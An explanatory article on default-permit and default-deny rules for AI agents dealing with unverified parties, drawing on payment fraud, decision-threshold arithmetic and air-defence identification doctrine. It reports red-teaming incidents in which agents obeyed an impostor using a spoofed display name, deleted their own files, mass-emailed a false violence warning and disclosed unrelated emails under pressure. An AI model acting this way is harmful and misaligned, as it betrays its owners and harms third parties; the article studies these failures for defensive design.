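# Default-permit and default-deny rules for AI agents dealing with unidentified parties

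## What are default-permit and default-deny rules, and when is a party unidentified?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, with tools that let it send messages, move money or change files. Agents that work for one person or firm increasingly deal with outsiders, such as sellers, customers and other people's agents. Often the agent cannot check who an outsider is, or whether the outsider represents the company it names. The agent still has to do something, so its designers need to give it a rule for these cases. Two simple rules with long histories are default-permit, which allows any act that is not specifically forbidden, and default-deny, which blocks any act that is not specifically allowed.

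A coalition of global banks warned in September 2026 that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*). Two months later, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) described pilots of "know-your-agent" controls by Visa, BILL, Billtrust and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys. The name echoes the "know your customer" checks that banks run on their clients.

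### A change of bank details

Suppose a furniture maker with a dozen employees leaves an AI agent to order timber, match invoices to deliveries and schedule payments. The agent gets a message from another agent it has never dealt with, which says it is the accounts agent of the firm's regular timber supplier. The sender quotes the correct number for an outstanding $20,000 invoice, due in nine days, and asks the firm to send payments to a new bank account from now on.

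Suppliers do change banks and hand their billing over to new software, but this is also how a very common fraud works. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or a manager, or breaks into their mailbox, and gets a firm to send money to the wrong account. The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime for the FBI, put losses from it at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. CyberScoop reported that most of that fraud went through wire transfers, which are hard to reverse.

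The purchasing agent may lack four kinds of information about the party. *Identity* is who the party is, which here means which program sent the message and which company runs it. *Authority* is whom the party acts for, and whether that person or organisation gave it the power to do so. *Entitlement* is whether the party, or whoever it represents, has a right to what it asks for. *Intent* is what the party is trying to achieve.

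In ordinary life, a familiar voice from the supplier's accounts office settles all four well enough at once, but it is easy to settle one without the others. If the message carries a valid digital signature showing that a well-known billing company runs the program, that settles identity but not whether the timber supplier ever hired the company. If the supplier confirms by phone that it did, it may have hired the company only to send out invoices, which is a much smaller power than redirecting the money. Even an agent with full powers may ask for something its principal has no right to, such as a second payment for an invoice the firm settled last week. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) identifies a gap here in existing technology, which can establish identity and delegate authority but does not in itself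 prove that a concrete request satisfies the policy that applies to it. Even if the request does satisfy the policy, the supplier may be close to bankruptcy, with no plan to deliver the next order.

The reverse inference also fails. An honest, well-meaning bookkeeper can still mistype an account number. Entitlement can be clear even when identity is unknown, as when a market trader owes change to a customer whose name he never learns. So an agent does not need all four answers for every act, and it needs none of them to send someone a public price list.

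Payment rules make similar distinctions. Nacha, which writes the rules for the main US network for direct bank payments, now defines "False Pretenses" as inducing a payment by misrepresenting one's identity, one's authority to act for somebody else, or who owns the account that receives the money. Account ownership is the entitlement question in the furniture maker's case. The definition covers someone impersonating a vendor but not scams over fake, non-existent or shoddy goods, where the seller may be who it claims to be and the problem is what it intends to deliver. Since 19 June 2026, every business that sends payments through the network has had to maintain procedures for spotting payments made under false pretenses.

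You learn less from knowing an AI agent's identity than from knowing a person's. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, points out that the same prompt can lead to materially different actions on successive runs, so you can't identify an agent by its behaviour. It matters more that the agent, a short-lived and replaceable program, is securely linked to the person or organisation it works for.

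Agents can also mistake a display name for proof of identity or authority. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents. One researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, the agent accepted the false name and deleted its own memory and configuration files at the researcher's request. The study was designed to find failures rather than count them, so it doesn't give a rate.

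An *unidentified party* is a person, agent or object whose identity or authority the decision-maker cannot verify when a decision is due. The supplier's agent may be unidentified on Monday and identified on Tuesday, after a call to the phone number the firm already had on file. Doubt about a party's entitlement or intent does not make it unidentified. A long-standing customer who asks for a refund she doesn't deserve is still an identified party.

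Standards bodies have started with the easier part of this problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, separates the questions of how to identify an agent, how to authenticate it, how it could prove its authority for a specific action and how it might convey its intent. NIST's first effort would cover only agents inside organisations, where there is more control over them. It would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, such as the one that just contacted the furniture maker.

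### What a default decides

A policy includes specific rules as well as a default. For example, the purchasing agent might be forbidden to pay any account on its bank's fraud list, and allowed to accept any change that the supplier's director has confirmed by phone. Monday's message meets neither condition, so the default applies. Under default-permit, the agent enters the new bank details because no rule forbids it, while under default-deny, it keeps the old details until something authorizes the change.

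More generally, sort all the requests for some act into three groups: *A*, which a specific rule allows; *F*, which a specific rule forbids; and *R*, the remainder. A default-permit agent carries out the requests in *A* and *R*, while a default-deny agent carries out only those in *A*. The two differ only on *R*, so the choice of default would make no difference if the specific rules covered every request. In practice, a default-deny agent can be less strict than a default-permit agent if the first has broad exceptions and the second has a long list of prohibitions.

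Ranum (2005) recalls in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* that network managers ran early internet firewalls on a default-permit rule, switching off a few incoming services they knew to be risky and letting everything else through. He later persuaded a client with a banking website to use default deny. The machine that distributed incoming traffic compared each request with a complete list of correctly formed addresses and sent anything that did not match to a locked-down server. An attack that nobody has thought of gets in under default permit, but default deny sends it to the locked-down server, along with any legitimate request that somebody forgot to list.

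An agent can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is doing something for a party that was not entitled to it, such as sending the $20,000 to an impostor. A *false refusal* is declining to do something for a party that was entitled to it, such as ignoring the new details when the supplier really has moved banks. Both definitions depend on whether the party was entitled, so an agent that pays an unverified stranger who happens to be genuine has been careless but has made neither error. False acceptances are much easier to see afterwards. The IC3 table, for example, lists losses from crime but not the harm to an honest supplier who was paid three weeks late. Which default does less harm depends on how common each kind of party is and how much harm each error does, which a short formula can combine.

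A refusal under default-deny can be temporary while the agent asks a question, rings the supplier or waits. With nine days available, a two-day delay does almost no harm.

### Why a default belongs to an act

Distrust of strangers can lead people either to hold back or to act. An office worker who distrusts an unexpected attachment leaves it unopened, but an air-defence crew that distrusts an aircraft that does not answer its signals may fire on it. Calling air defence "default-deny" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean denying the aircraft passage or denying the crew permission to shoot, which lead to opposite results. Armed forces avoid the ambiguity by applying the rule to firing, through a standing order called the weapons control status.

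| Act | Default-permit | Default-deny | What a suspicious person would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a stranger's file | It opens unless a scanner flags it | It stays closed until something vouches for it | Deny |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The new details go in unless something forbids it | The old details stay until something clears the change | Deny |
| Block an unknown sender | The agent blocks the sender unless it is a known contact | The sender can keep writing unless there is evidence of abuse | Permit |
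| Fire on an unknown aircraft | The crew fires unless something marks it as friendly | The crew holds fire unless something marks it as hostile | Permit |

Default-deny differs from a general preference for doing nothing, though the two are easy to confuse. The last item on Ranum's list of dumb ideas is "Action is Better Than Inaction", and he advises that it is often easier to avoid doing something dumb than to do something smart. This seems right for an executive considering untested technology, since waiting a year does little harm. But the advice assumes that waiting is safe, and neither a battery crew under real attack nor a firm whose supplier has closed its old account can assume that.

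Several defaults can also apply to one payment. Nacha's rules require businesses and banks to have risk-based procedures for catching fraud, but do not require anyone to screen every payment or to check payments before processing them. The network's default is therefore still roughly to permit a payment. The rules allow the paying firm to set stricter controls, and suggest controls on changes to payment information as an example. The furniture maker could reasonably permit its agent by default to reply to a stranger with a question, but deny by default any attempt by the agent to change where the money goes.

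### Cooperate, decline, or act against

An agent can cooperate with a stranger by doing what it asks, decline to do it, or act against the stranger. Acting against the stranger includes blocking it, reporting it or retaliating, for instance by cancelling the supplier's other orders. This does the stranger new harm, while declining withholds a benefit. Under Nacha's guidance, a bank that finds a suspicious payment might decline to keep processing it. The bank might also ask the receiving bank to freeze the funds, which acts against an account holder who may have done nothing wrong.

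Acting against somebody is different in kind from declining their request, so the two need separate defaults. An agent may have good reason to withhold $20,000 from somebody because it doesn't know who they are, but that is a poor reason to report them as a criminal.

Two incidents in the Shapira study show how an agent can go wrong when dealing with unidentified parties. In one, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent named Ash, told it that a certain man was planning violence, and asked it to warn everybody it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes worried recipients were writing in. Ash was cooperating with an impostor and acting against a third person who had asked it for nothing. In the other, a researcher had Ash try to delete an email containing her (fictional) password, and Ash later posted about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for agents. An agent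 outside the laboratory then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft, even though the password's owner had requested the deletion herself.

Declining can also do harm, even though it looks like the safe middle course. If the supplier's old account has closed, the firm's payment will bounce and the next load of timber may not come, leaving a dozen people with nothing to build with. In a more serious case, an agent that manages a clinic's records turns away an unknown doctor who is asking about an unconscious patient's allergies. The patient may die even though the agent disclosed nothing and attacked nobody.

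### Two fields with experience, and the limits of the comparison

Air defence and computer security have faced this choice for longer and more often than any other field. Both routinely meet unidentified parties, and both had to write their defaults down in advance because a crew has little time to decide about an aircraft and nobody can review every packet of data. Their mistakes have also left a long record, in inquiries into aircraft shot down in error and in decades of break-ins. Computer security now usually denies by default. NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Deny By Default*, tells organisations to deny network traffic by default and "allow network communications traffic by exception". Air forces change the default with the situation. In a post drawing on public comments about its concept paper, NIST described many of the problems of AI agents as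 the same issues that have troubled identity management for decades.

The military comparison needs care because firing on the wrong aircraft kills its crew, and failing to fire can also kill. Most purchasing decisions carry no comparable risk either way. A firm that wrongly turns away its supplier on Monday can apologise and pay on Thursday. Some of an agent's acts are irreversible, though, such as disclosing a file.

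A battery crew may also have only seconds to decide, while a purchasing agent usually has time to make a phone call. When an agent does seem to be short of time, the pressure often comes from the party making the request, which is itself a reason for suspicion. One of the researchers in the Shapira study got an agent to hand over records of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, partly by insisting that time was running out.

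War also has declared enemies, so a crew that learns which country an aircraft belongs to learns a good deal about its probable purpose. Commerce has no declared sides, so identity reveals less about intent. A verified company can still cheat, and an anonymous buyer may simply want to buy a chair. Fraudsters also imitate the parties a firm is most eager to pay.

Finally, an air-defence battery usually receives no request from an aircraft. Its crew has to decide whether to act against the aircraft, while the purchasing agent must first decide whether to cooperate. Air defence is therefore most useful as a comparison for blocking, reporting and retaliating, and computer security for opening, paying and disclosing. The computer security comparison also has a weakness. To deny by default, someone has to list in advance what to allow, and Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can do that for an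 agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

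## Which default costs less?

In the simplest case, which default costs less depends on only three numbers: *p*, the chance that a party is not entitled to what it asks for; *L*, the loss from a false acceptance; and *G*, the loss from a false refusal. A "bad party" here is one that is not entitled, even if it has only made a mistake. All other parties are "honest". The amounts and percentages in the examples are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

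### The break-even point

If an agent accepts a request, it loses *L* whenever the party is bad, so accepting costs *pL* on average. If it refuses, it loses *G* whenever the party is honest, which costs (1 − *p*)*G* on average. Refusing is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a stranger asks a shop's agent for $2,000 of goods now and promises to pay later. Turning away an honest customer costs the shop $20 in profit and goodwill. The agent should refuse if the chance of nonpayment is above 20/2,020, or about 1%, so it should refuse even a stranger who is 98% likely to pay. If the stranger instead asks for a $1 sample, and turning away an honest customer still costs $20, the threshold rises to 20/21, or about 95%. The agent should then send the sample even to someone who is probably a cheat. A single default for strangers would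 get one of these requests wrong, so the agent needs a rule that varies with the act requested.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general version of this threshold and notes that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In the paper's example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and the bank also loses the 2% it would have earned. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains $20, since it may prevent further fraud or lead to an arrest. *L* and *G* should therefore each measure the difference in money between the wrong decision and the right one. For a $2,000 payment, *L* becomes $2,020 and *G* becomes $60, which raises the threshold from 1% to 2.9%. Because *G* grows with the payment, the threshold never falls below about 2%, however large the payment.

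*G* also depends on what happens after a refusal. The furniture maker's agent risks $20,000 if it accepts the new bank details. If refusing only means keeping the old details for two days while somebody rings the supplier, *G* might be $5, and the agent should refuse unless the chance of fraud is below about 1 in 4,000. If the old account has closed and a missed delivery would idle the workshop at a cost of $5,000, the threshold rises to 20%. Refusing by default therefore makes sense much more often for a firm that can make its refusals short and easy to reverse.

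### When a check is worth paying for

Ringing the supplier is a check, and checks cost something and make mistakes. Suppose the shop can run one for $1 that passes 95% of honest parties and 10% of bad ones, and that its agent then accepts whoever passes. The average cost has three parts: the $1, the loss from bad parties that get through (0.10 × *pL*) and the loss from honest parties that fail (0.05 × (1 − *p*)*G*). With *L* at $2,000 and *G* at $20, the average costs per request are:

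| Chance that a party is bad | Accept all | Refuse all | Check, then accept those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $1.00 | $19.99 | $2.10 |
| 5% | $100.00 | $19.00 | $11.95 |
| 20% | $400.00 | $16.00 | $41.80 |

Refusal becomes cheaper than checking when more strangers are bad, because passing this check is only moderately good evidence that a stranger is safe. When 5% of strangers are bad, about 0.6% of those who pass are bad, which is under the 1% threshold. When 20% are bad, about 2.6% of those who pass are bad, so the agent should refuse them as well, and the dollar spent on the check is wasted. With these figures, checking is the cheapest option when *p* is between about 0.1% and 8%. A stricter check would widen that range, and one that let through fewer than about 3.5% of bad parties would be cheaper than refusal even at *p* = 20%.

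Doctors face this choice when deciding whether to order a diagnostic test. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only in between. Refusing a stranger corresponds to treating the patient, since both are precautions that do harm when they are unnecessary.

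If *p* stays at 5% and the stakes vary, the shop's agent should accept without checking when *L* is below about $43, check when it is between $43 and about $3,400, and refuse without checking when it is higher. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that an AI agent acting on possibly outdated memories can likewise go from acting without checking, to checking, to refusing as the loss from an error grows. Their example is a shipping address saved sixty days ago, which an agent might use unchecked for routine documents but should confirm before it ships something valuable. With a perfect check, an agent never needs to refuse without checking, as long as the check costs less than the refusals it avoids ($19 per request for the shop).

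They also ran simulations in which only the size of the possible loss changed, with 500 cases at each level. Their agent checked 0% of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. It took no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss took harmful actions in 64.2% of them.

C. K. Chow began the formal study of when to leave a case undecided. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an item, and *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the problem to an earlier paper of his, from 1957. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes out the rule for two classes. If a wrong label costs 1 and declining costs *c*, the system should decline when the probability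 of the first class is between *c* and 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the system should use a label only when it is more than 80% sure of it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that declining is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.5, because a random guess between two classes costs 0.5 on average.

In Chow's sense, a system that declines a case leaves it open at a fixed cost, often by passing it to a person, whereas refusing a stranger settles the case. Suppose the shop's agent can hand any request to a manager whose time costs $5 and who never makes a mistake. Handing over is then the cheapest choice whenever *p* is between 0.25% and 75%, a far wider range than for the $1 check. But real managers make mistakes too, and one who passes 10% of bad parties amounts to a check that costs $5 instead of $1.

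A check can also be accurate but test for the wrong thing. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026), an economic model of automated trade, separates proof of an agent's mandate from proof that the agent followed its declared rule, and verification in the model reduces suspicion only about the claims it covers. Suppose half of the shop's bad parties are impostors and the other half are real firms that do not intend to pay. A perfect identity check would stop all the impostors but none of the firms. At *p* = 5%, relying on it would cost over $50 per request, compared with $19 for refusing everyone.

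### What a missing credential proves

An agent's suspicion of a stranger without a credential should depend mostly on how many honest parties also lack one.

Suppose that 100 of 2,000 strangers are bad (*p* = 5%) and that no bad party can get a credential. If the credential is new and 90% of honest parties lack it, then 1,710 honest strangers and 100 bad ones have no credential. A stranger without one is bad with probability 100/1,810, or about 5.5%, so the agent has learned almost nothing. If only 5% of honest parties lack it, then 95 honest strangers have no credential, and the probability rises to 100/195, or about 51%. In general, a missing credential multiplies the odds that a party is bad by the share of bad parties without one divided by the share of honest parties without one. The multiplier is about 1.1 in the first case and 20 in the second.

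For an act where *L* is $100 and *G* is $20, the threshold is about 17%. The agent should therefore accept strangers without a credential in the first case and refuse them in the second. Refusing becomes the better default once about three-quarters of honest parties hold the credential, so a firm that sets its default when a credential is new will need to revisit it as the credential spreads. Even when only 5% of honest parties lack the credential, refusing turns away 95 of them along with the 100 bad ones, and those 95 may well be the smallest or newest firms. An air-defence crew must similarly judge whether an aircraft that does not answer its signals is hostile, and in Iraq in 2003 nearly all aircraft were friendly.

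Some bad parties get credentials by stealing them or signing up under false names. If 20% of bad parties and 95% of honest parties have one, about 1.1% of the holders are bad, which is still slightly too many for the $2,000 order. If instead only 10% of honest parties have one, 9.5% of the holders are bad, nearly twice the rate among strangers in general, so holding the credential should count against a party. This could happen when a credential is new, since fraudsters have more reason than most people to get one quickly.

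### How a lenient rule attracts bad parties

The value of *p*, which we have so far treated as fixed, depends partly on the agent's own rule, because bad parties go where they expect to succeed.

Suppose the shop gets 1,000 requests a month for $2,000 of goods on credit, five of them from fraudsters. Accepting all of them costs $10,000 a month and refusing all of them costs $19,900, so the shop accepts. Other fraudsters hear about this, and 25 more apply each month. Accepting now costs $60,000, so the shop switches to refusing and the extra fraudsters stop applying. The shop should compare what each rule costs once fraudsters have responded to it, which is $60,000 a month for accepting and $19,900 for refusing. If it looked only at the current share of fraudsters, it would wrongly conclude that accepting was safe again.

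A check deters fraudsters only if it makes their attempts unprofitable. A fraudster with a 10% chance of getting $2,000 of goods can profitably spend up to $200 on each attempt. If an attempt costs five cents and a new name is free, as it is with email, the check would have to stop all but 1 in 40,000 attempts to remove the profit. A deposit works better. If parties forfeit $250 when they fail the check, a fraudster with the same 10% chance loses an average of $25 per attempt. But 5% of honest parties also fail, so the deposit costs honest parties an average of $12.50 each, and some will shop elsewhere.

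Bad parties also choose which act to ask for, so *p* can depend on *L*. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, note that the medical version of the formula is valid only if the probability of disease and the value of each outcome are independent. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, of which 950 are for a free price list and 50 are for $2,000 of goods, and ten of the requests come from bad parties. The average *p* is 1% and the average *L* is $100, which suggests a loss of $1 per request from accepting everyone. But nobody needs to cheat to get a free price list, and if all ten bad parties ask for the goods, the loss is $20 per request and *p* for the goods is 20%. An agent therefore needs a separate estimate of *p* for each act.

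Elkan proves a formula for updating old estimates when the share of bad parties changes. If an agent gave a stranger a 0.5% chance of being bad when 1% of strangers were bad, it should raise that estimate to about 2.6% once 5% are. That increase is enough to make the agent refuse the $2,000 order it would have accepted before. The formula holds only if bad parties become more common but otherwise look the same to the agent, and fraudsters who learn what it looks for will also change how they look to it.

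### Where the calculation breaks down

Often nobody knows *p*, but the agent only needs to know which side of the threshold it is on. The agent can send the $1 sample without a careful estimate, because hardly any group of strangers is 95% bad. The decision is harder when the plausible range for *p* includes the threshold. If *p* for the $2,000 order is somewhere between 0.2% and 3%, accepting costs between $4 and $60, refusing costs about $20, and using the $1 check costs between $2.40 and $8 in total. The check is the cheapest option across the whole range, so the agent can choose it without knowing *p* more precisely. Refusing everyone makes *p* harder to learn, because the shop never finds out which of the people it turned away would have paid.

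The method does worse with strangers unlike any the agent has met. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguous cases, where the evidence points both ways, from novel ones, which differ too much from past examples for a prediction to be reliable. Chow's rule suits ambiguous cases and is optimal only if the probabilities are exact. In a novel case, the estimate of *p* is suspect, and someone may have constructed the case to mislead the system.

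An agent built on a language model could estimate *p* itself, but it might not act on its estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold in test instructions, for example by telling models to answer only if they are more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of scoring with penalties of up to 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question. When the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using each model's reported confidence, all ten models scored better on a very difficult exam. All ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering, mainly because they were overconfident.

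Other researchers have had somewhat better results from telling models how bad each outcome would be. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) cites one study in which models moved in the right direction but stayed far from the best policy, and another in which this information helped mainly the models that reason before they answer. Derner's own system takes the decision away from the model by turning its answers about an instruction to a robot into probabilities, then using a fixed table of losses to determine whether the robot acts, asks or refuses. The loss is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, which includes one from an unauthorised person, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 2 for asking about an unsafe one. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot acts when the chance that it is unsafe is below about 5%, refuses above 60% and asks in between. In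 tests with three small models, the system carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. Asking about an unsafe instruction carries a loss because a person who insists may talk the robot into it, and an agent that questions a possible impostor takes a similar risk.

Irreversible losses are a different problem. As *L* grows, the threshold approaches zero, so an agent facing an unlimited loss should always refuse, provided that refusing is safe, which it is not for the clinic's unconscious patient. Averages can also hide the risk of ruin. A 0.1% chance of losing $2 million has the same average loss as a certain loss of $2,000, but it could close the furniture maker for good. The memory-checking agent from Wang, Wang and colleagues may therefore act only if the chance of a loss above a set size is also below a set limit, however low the average loss is. For cases where nobody can quantify the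 harm of refusing, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes how to fix a tolerable error rate among accepted cases and accept as many as possible within it. For example, a hospital might tolerate one wrongful disclosure in 10,000 without quantifying the harm of a disclosure.

An agent needs to compare the consequences of acting and refusing before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the agent should carry out one and hold back on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before discovering that they could not rebook it. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but an agent of any ability has to run its checks before taking a step it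 cannot undo.

*L* and *G* also depend on whose losses count. Suppose an agent holds a customer's file, and disclosing it to the wrong party would cost the firm $50 and the customer $1,950. With *G* at $20, the threshold is about 29% if only the firm's losses count, but 1% if the customer's count too. At *p* = 5%, an agent that minimises the firm's costs will hand over a file it should have kept. Leaving out third parties can also make an agent too strict. If refusing an honest supplier costs the firm $20 and the supplier another $200, counting the supplier's loss raises the threshold from 1% to about 10% when *L* is $2,000, so at *p* = 5% the agent should say yes. The firm has little reason to notice either mistake because others bear most of the loss.

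Finally, these averages count each decision separately, but thousands of firms may run the same agent. Suppose 10,000 firms each face one fraudulent request for $2,000, and the check passes 10% of such requests. If the errors are independent, about 1,000 frauds succeed and the firms lose about $2 million in total. If the same tricks fool every agent, there may instead be a 90% chance that no fraud succeeds and a 10% chance that all do, for a loss of $20 million. The average loss is still $2 million, but an insurer or a bank would find the second case much harder to survive. The 10% chance would also probably rise, because a fraudster who finds a trick that works on one agent can use it on the other 9,999. False refusals can be correlated too. If all of a supplier's customers use the same agent and it wrongly refuses the supplier, the supplier may lose its whole business rather than one order.

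## How do air-defence forces treat an aircraft they cannot identify?

Air-defence forces decide what an aircraft is separately from whether a crew may shoot at it. Operators identify an aircraft by its reply to a coded radio signal, its appearance on radar and the way it flies. Whether a crew may fire depends on a standing order, which sets the default. A crew may therefore have to hold fire against a known enemy, or may be allowed to fire at an unidentified aircraft.

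### How a coded question identifies a friend

Radar let crews detect aircraft at night, through cloud and much farther away than they could see, but friends and enemies looked much the same on the screen. In 1939 the US Navy mounted a rotating set of metal rods on a destroyer, which made the ship's radar echo grow and shrink regularly. This identified the ship, but an enemy could easily have copied the signal, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), a chapter of a report for the US Congress. Identification friend or foe (IFF) came to rely on a question and an answer instead.

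The chapter describes the Mark XII, the system on US aircraft and ships at the time. An exchange in its encrypted mode goes as follows:

1. A radar detects an aircraft, and an antenna mounted with the radar's own sends a radio question in the same direction.
2. The question consists of four timing pulses and then up to 32 pulses of encrypted data.
3. The aircraft's transponder, a radio that replies automatically, checks the data and ignores the question if the code is wrong.
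4. If the code is right, the transponder sends back three pulses on a different frequency, after one of 16 possible delays.
5. The reply goes out in all directions, so the questioner's equipment matches it with the direction of the radar beam and marks that blip as a friend.

The Mark XII also has unencrypted modes, in which an aircraft replies with one of 4,096 numbers. Airliners use one of these modes for air traffic control, where the number 7700 signals an emergency. An unencrypted reply is much weaker evidence of who is flying than an encrypted one, because it requires no secret code.

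Forces have to protect both the question and the answer. An enemy who could send a valid answer could fly through the defences, and one who could send a valid question could make friendly aircraft reveal their positions. He might be able to do either without breaking the code, by recording a valid signal and replaying it. Forces therefore have to change their codes often and get the new ones to every unit without losing any. Some Army air-defence units in Europe complained that the burden of handling the codes stifled their training.

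A planned successor, the Mark XV, would have changed codes automatically, perhaps every second. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1990 because it had become too complex and expensive. Planners had forecast a need for at least 17,000 sets, and some aircraft and vehicles would have gone without one because of the price. A more secure credential can make identification worse if it is too expensive for many friendly forces to carry.

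### What silence can mean

A correct coded reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993) calls question-and-answer systems "really just friend identifiers". A silent aircraft may be an enemy, a friend with a broken transponder or the wrong code, or a civilian aircraft without the encrypted mode. Enemy jamming may also be blocking the signals.

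Friendly aircraft sometimes deliberately avoid identifying themselves. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they had switched off their IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that a signal from either side would trigger a reply and give them away. Friendly aircraft were therefore especially likely to be silent in enemy airspace, where a silent aircraft looked most suspicious.

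Small drones have made an aircraft's failure to answer an identification signal even less informative. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on air defence, warns that many friendly drones have no identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment and may look identical to hostile ones.

A crew needs other evidence to identify an enemy. The crew of a radar plane may track a fighter as it takes off from an enemy airfield, but they can lose track of it behind a mountain or close to a friendly aircraft. Radar can also identify the type of a jet engine by detecting the motion of its fan blades. This distinguishes fighters from transports, but it can't distinguish a Boeing 757 airliner from a C-17 military transport, because they use the same engine. Knowing the type of aircraft does not always show which side it is on. Iraq and France fought on opposite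 sides in 1991, and both flew French-made aircraft. The US services agreed that no single measurement would be enough to identify an enemy.

### From "pending" to "hostile"

Operators label each track to record their current judgement. A track is the series of positions radar has recorded for one object. The definitions below follow the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), which took them mostly from a NATO standard. The department issued a newer edition in December 2022. The examples are illustrative.

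| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet tried to identify the track | Radar has just detected it |
| Unknown | Operators have evaluated the track but not identified it | It does not reply, and its course is unremarkable |
| Assumed friend | Operators assume it is a friend from its characteristics, behaviour or origin | It is flying home along a route reserved for friends |
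| Friend | It belongs to a declared, presumed or recognised friendly nation, faction or group | It gives the correct coded reply |
| Neutral | Its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality indicate that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | It is an airliner on its usual route |
| Suspect | It is potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality | It has come from enemy territory without replying |
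| Hostile | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate that it is a threat to friendly forces | Controllers watched it take off from an enemy airfield |

A track need not pass through these labels in order. Suppose a new track appears near a defended port. It starts as pending and becomes unknown when the aircraft fails to answer. When the aircraft turns towards the port, the operator changes the label to suspect. The pilot then radios a controller, proves who he is and gives a position that matches the track, so the label changes to friend. If the radar later confuses the aircraft with another flying close by, the operator may have to identify it again.

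The overall commander approves the criteria for each label and decides who may apply them, so the same behaviour can lead to different labels in different operations. Some criteria let operators give a whole formation the label of one aircraft in it, a shortcut known informally as "guilt by association". This usually works, but a friendly fighter chasing an enemy could be given the enemy's label. Patriot batteries and some warships can also assign labels automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that automatic labelling saves time when there are many aircraft, but can lead crews to fire on friendly or civilian aircraft, or to hold fire on an enemy.

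Identifying an aircraft as hostile does not by itself authorise anyone to fire on it. US doctrine separates the authority to identify a track, to prepare an attack on it and to carry out the attack. A commander can delegate the first two and keep the third. For aircraft, a battery must normally ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each track. If a battery loses all communications, its commander takes full responsibility for firing under the orders already in force. The default matters most in that situation, because nobody else can correct the crew's judgement.

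### Weapons hold, tight and free

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define three weapons control statuses, or standing orders on firing:

| Status | Definition | Default on firing |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | "Units may only fire in self-defense or when ordered by proper higher authority" | Deny, even for aircraft identified as hostile |
| Weapons tight | "Units may only fire on targets identified as hostile in accordance with current ROE" | Deny, unless something marks the aircraft as hostile |
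| Weapons free | Units may fire at "any target not positively identified as friendly in accordance with current ROE" | Permit, unless something marks the aircraft as friendly |

ROE (rules of engagement) are the wider orders on when forces may fight. These definitions come from the 2017 edition, which the Joint Chiefs replaced in April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists the changes the Air Force made to its own doctrine to match. The only identification change it lists is replacing "attaining" with "achieving" in one definition, and it does not mention the three statuses.

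Weapons free lets a crew fire on aircraft that are neither confirmed friends nor identified enemies, while weapons tight does not. This group includes airliners labelled neutral and assumed friends. Neither has been "positively identified as friendly", so under weapons free they depend on the rules of engagement for protection. Weapons hold and weapons tight treat unknown aircraft alike but differ over known enemies, which a crew on hold may fire on only in self-defence or under orders.

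US air defence usually follows a default-deny rule for firing, because weapons tight is the normal status. Commanders can set different statuses for different weapons, places and threats at the same time. For example, they might declare a weapons free zone around a key government building while the surrounding area stays on tight or hold.

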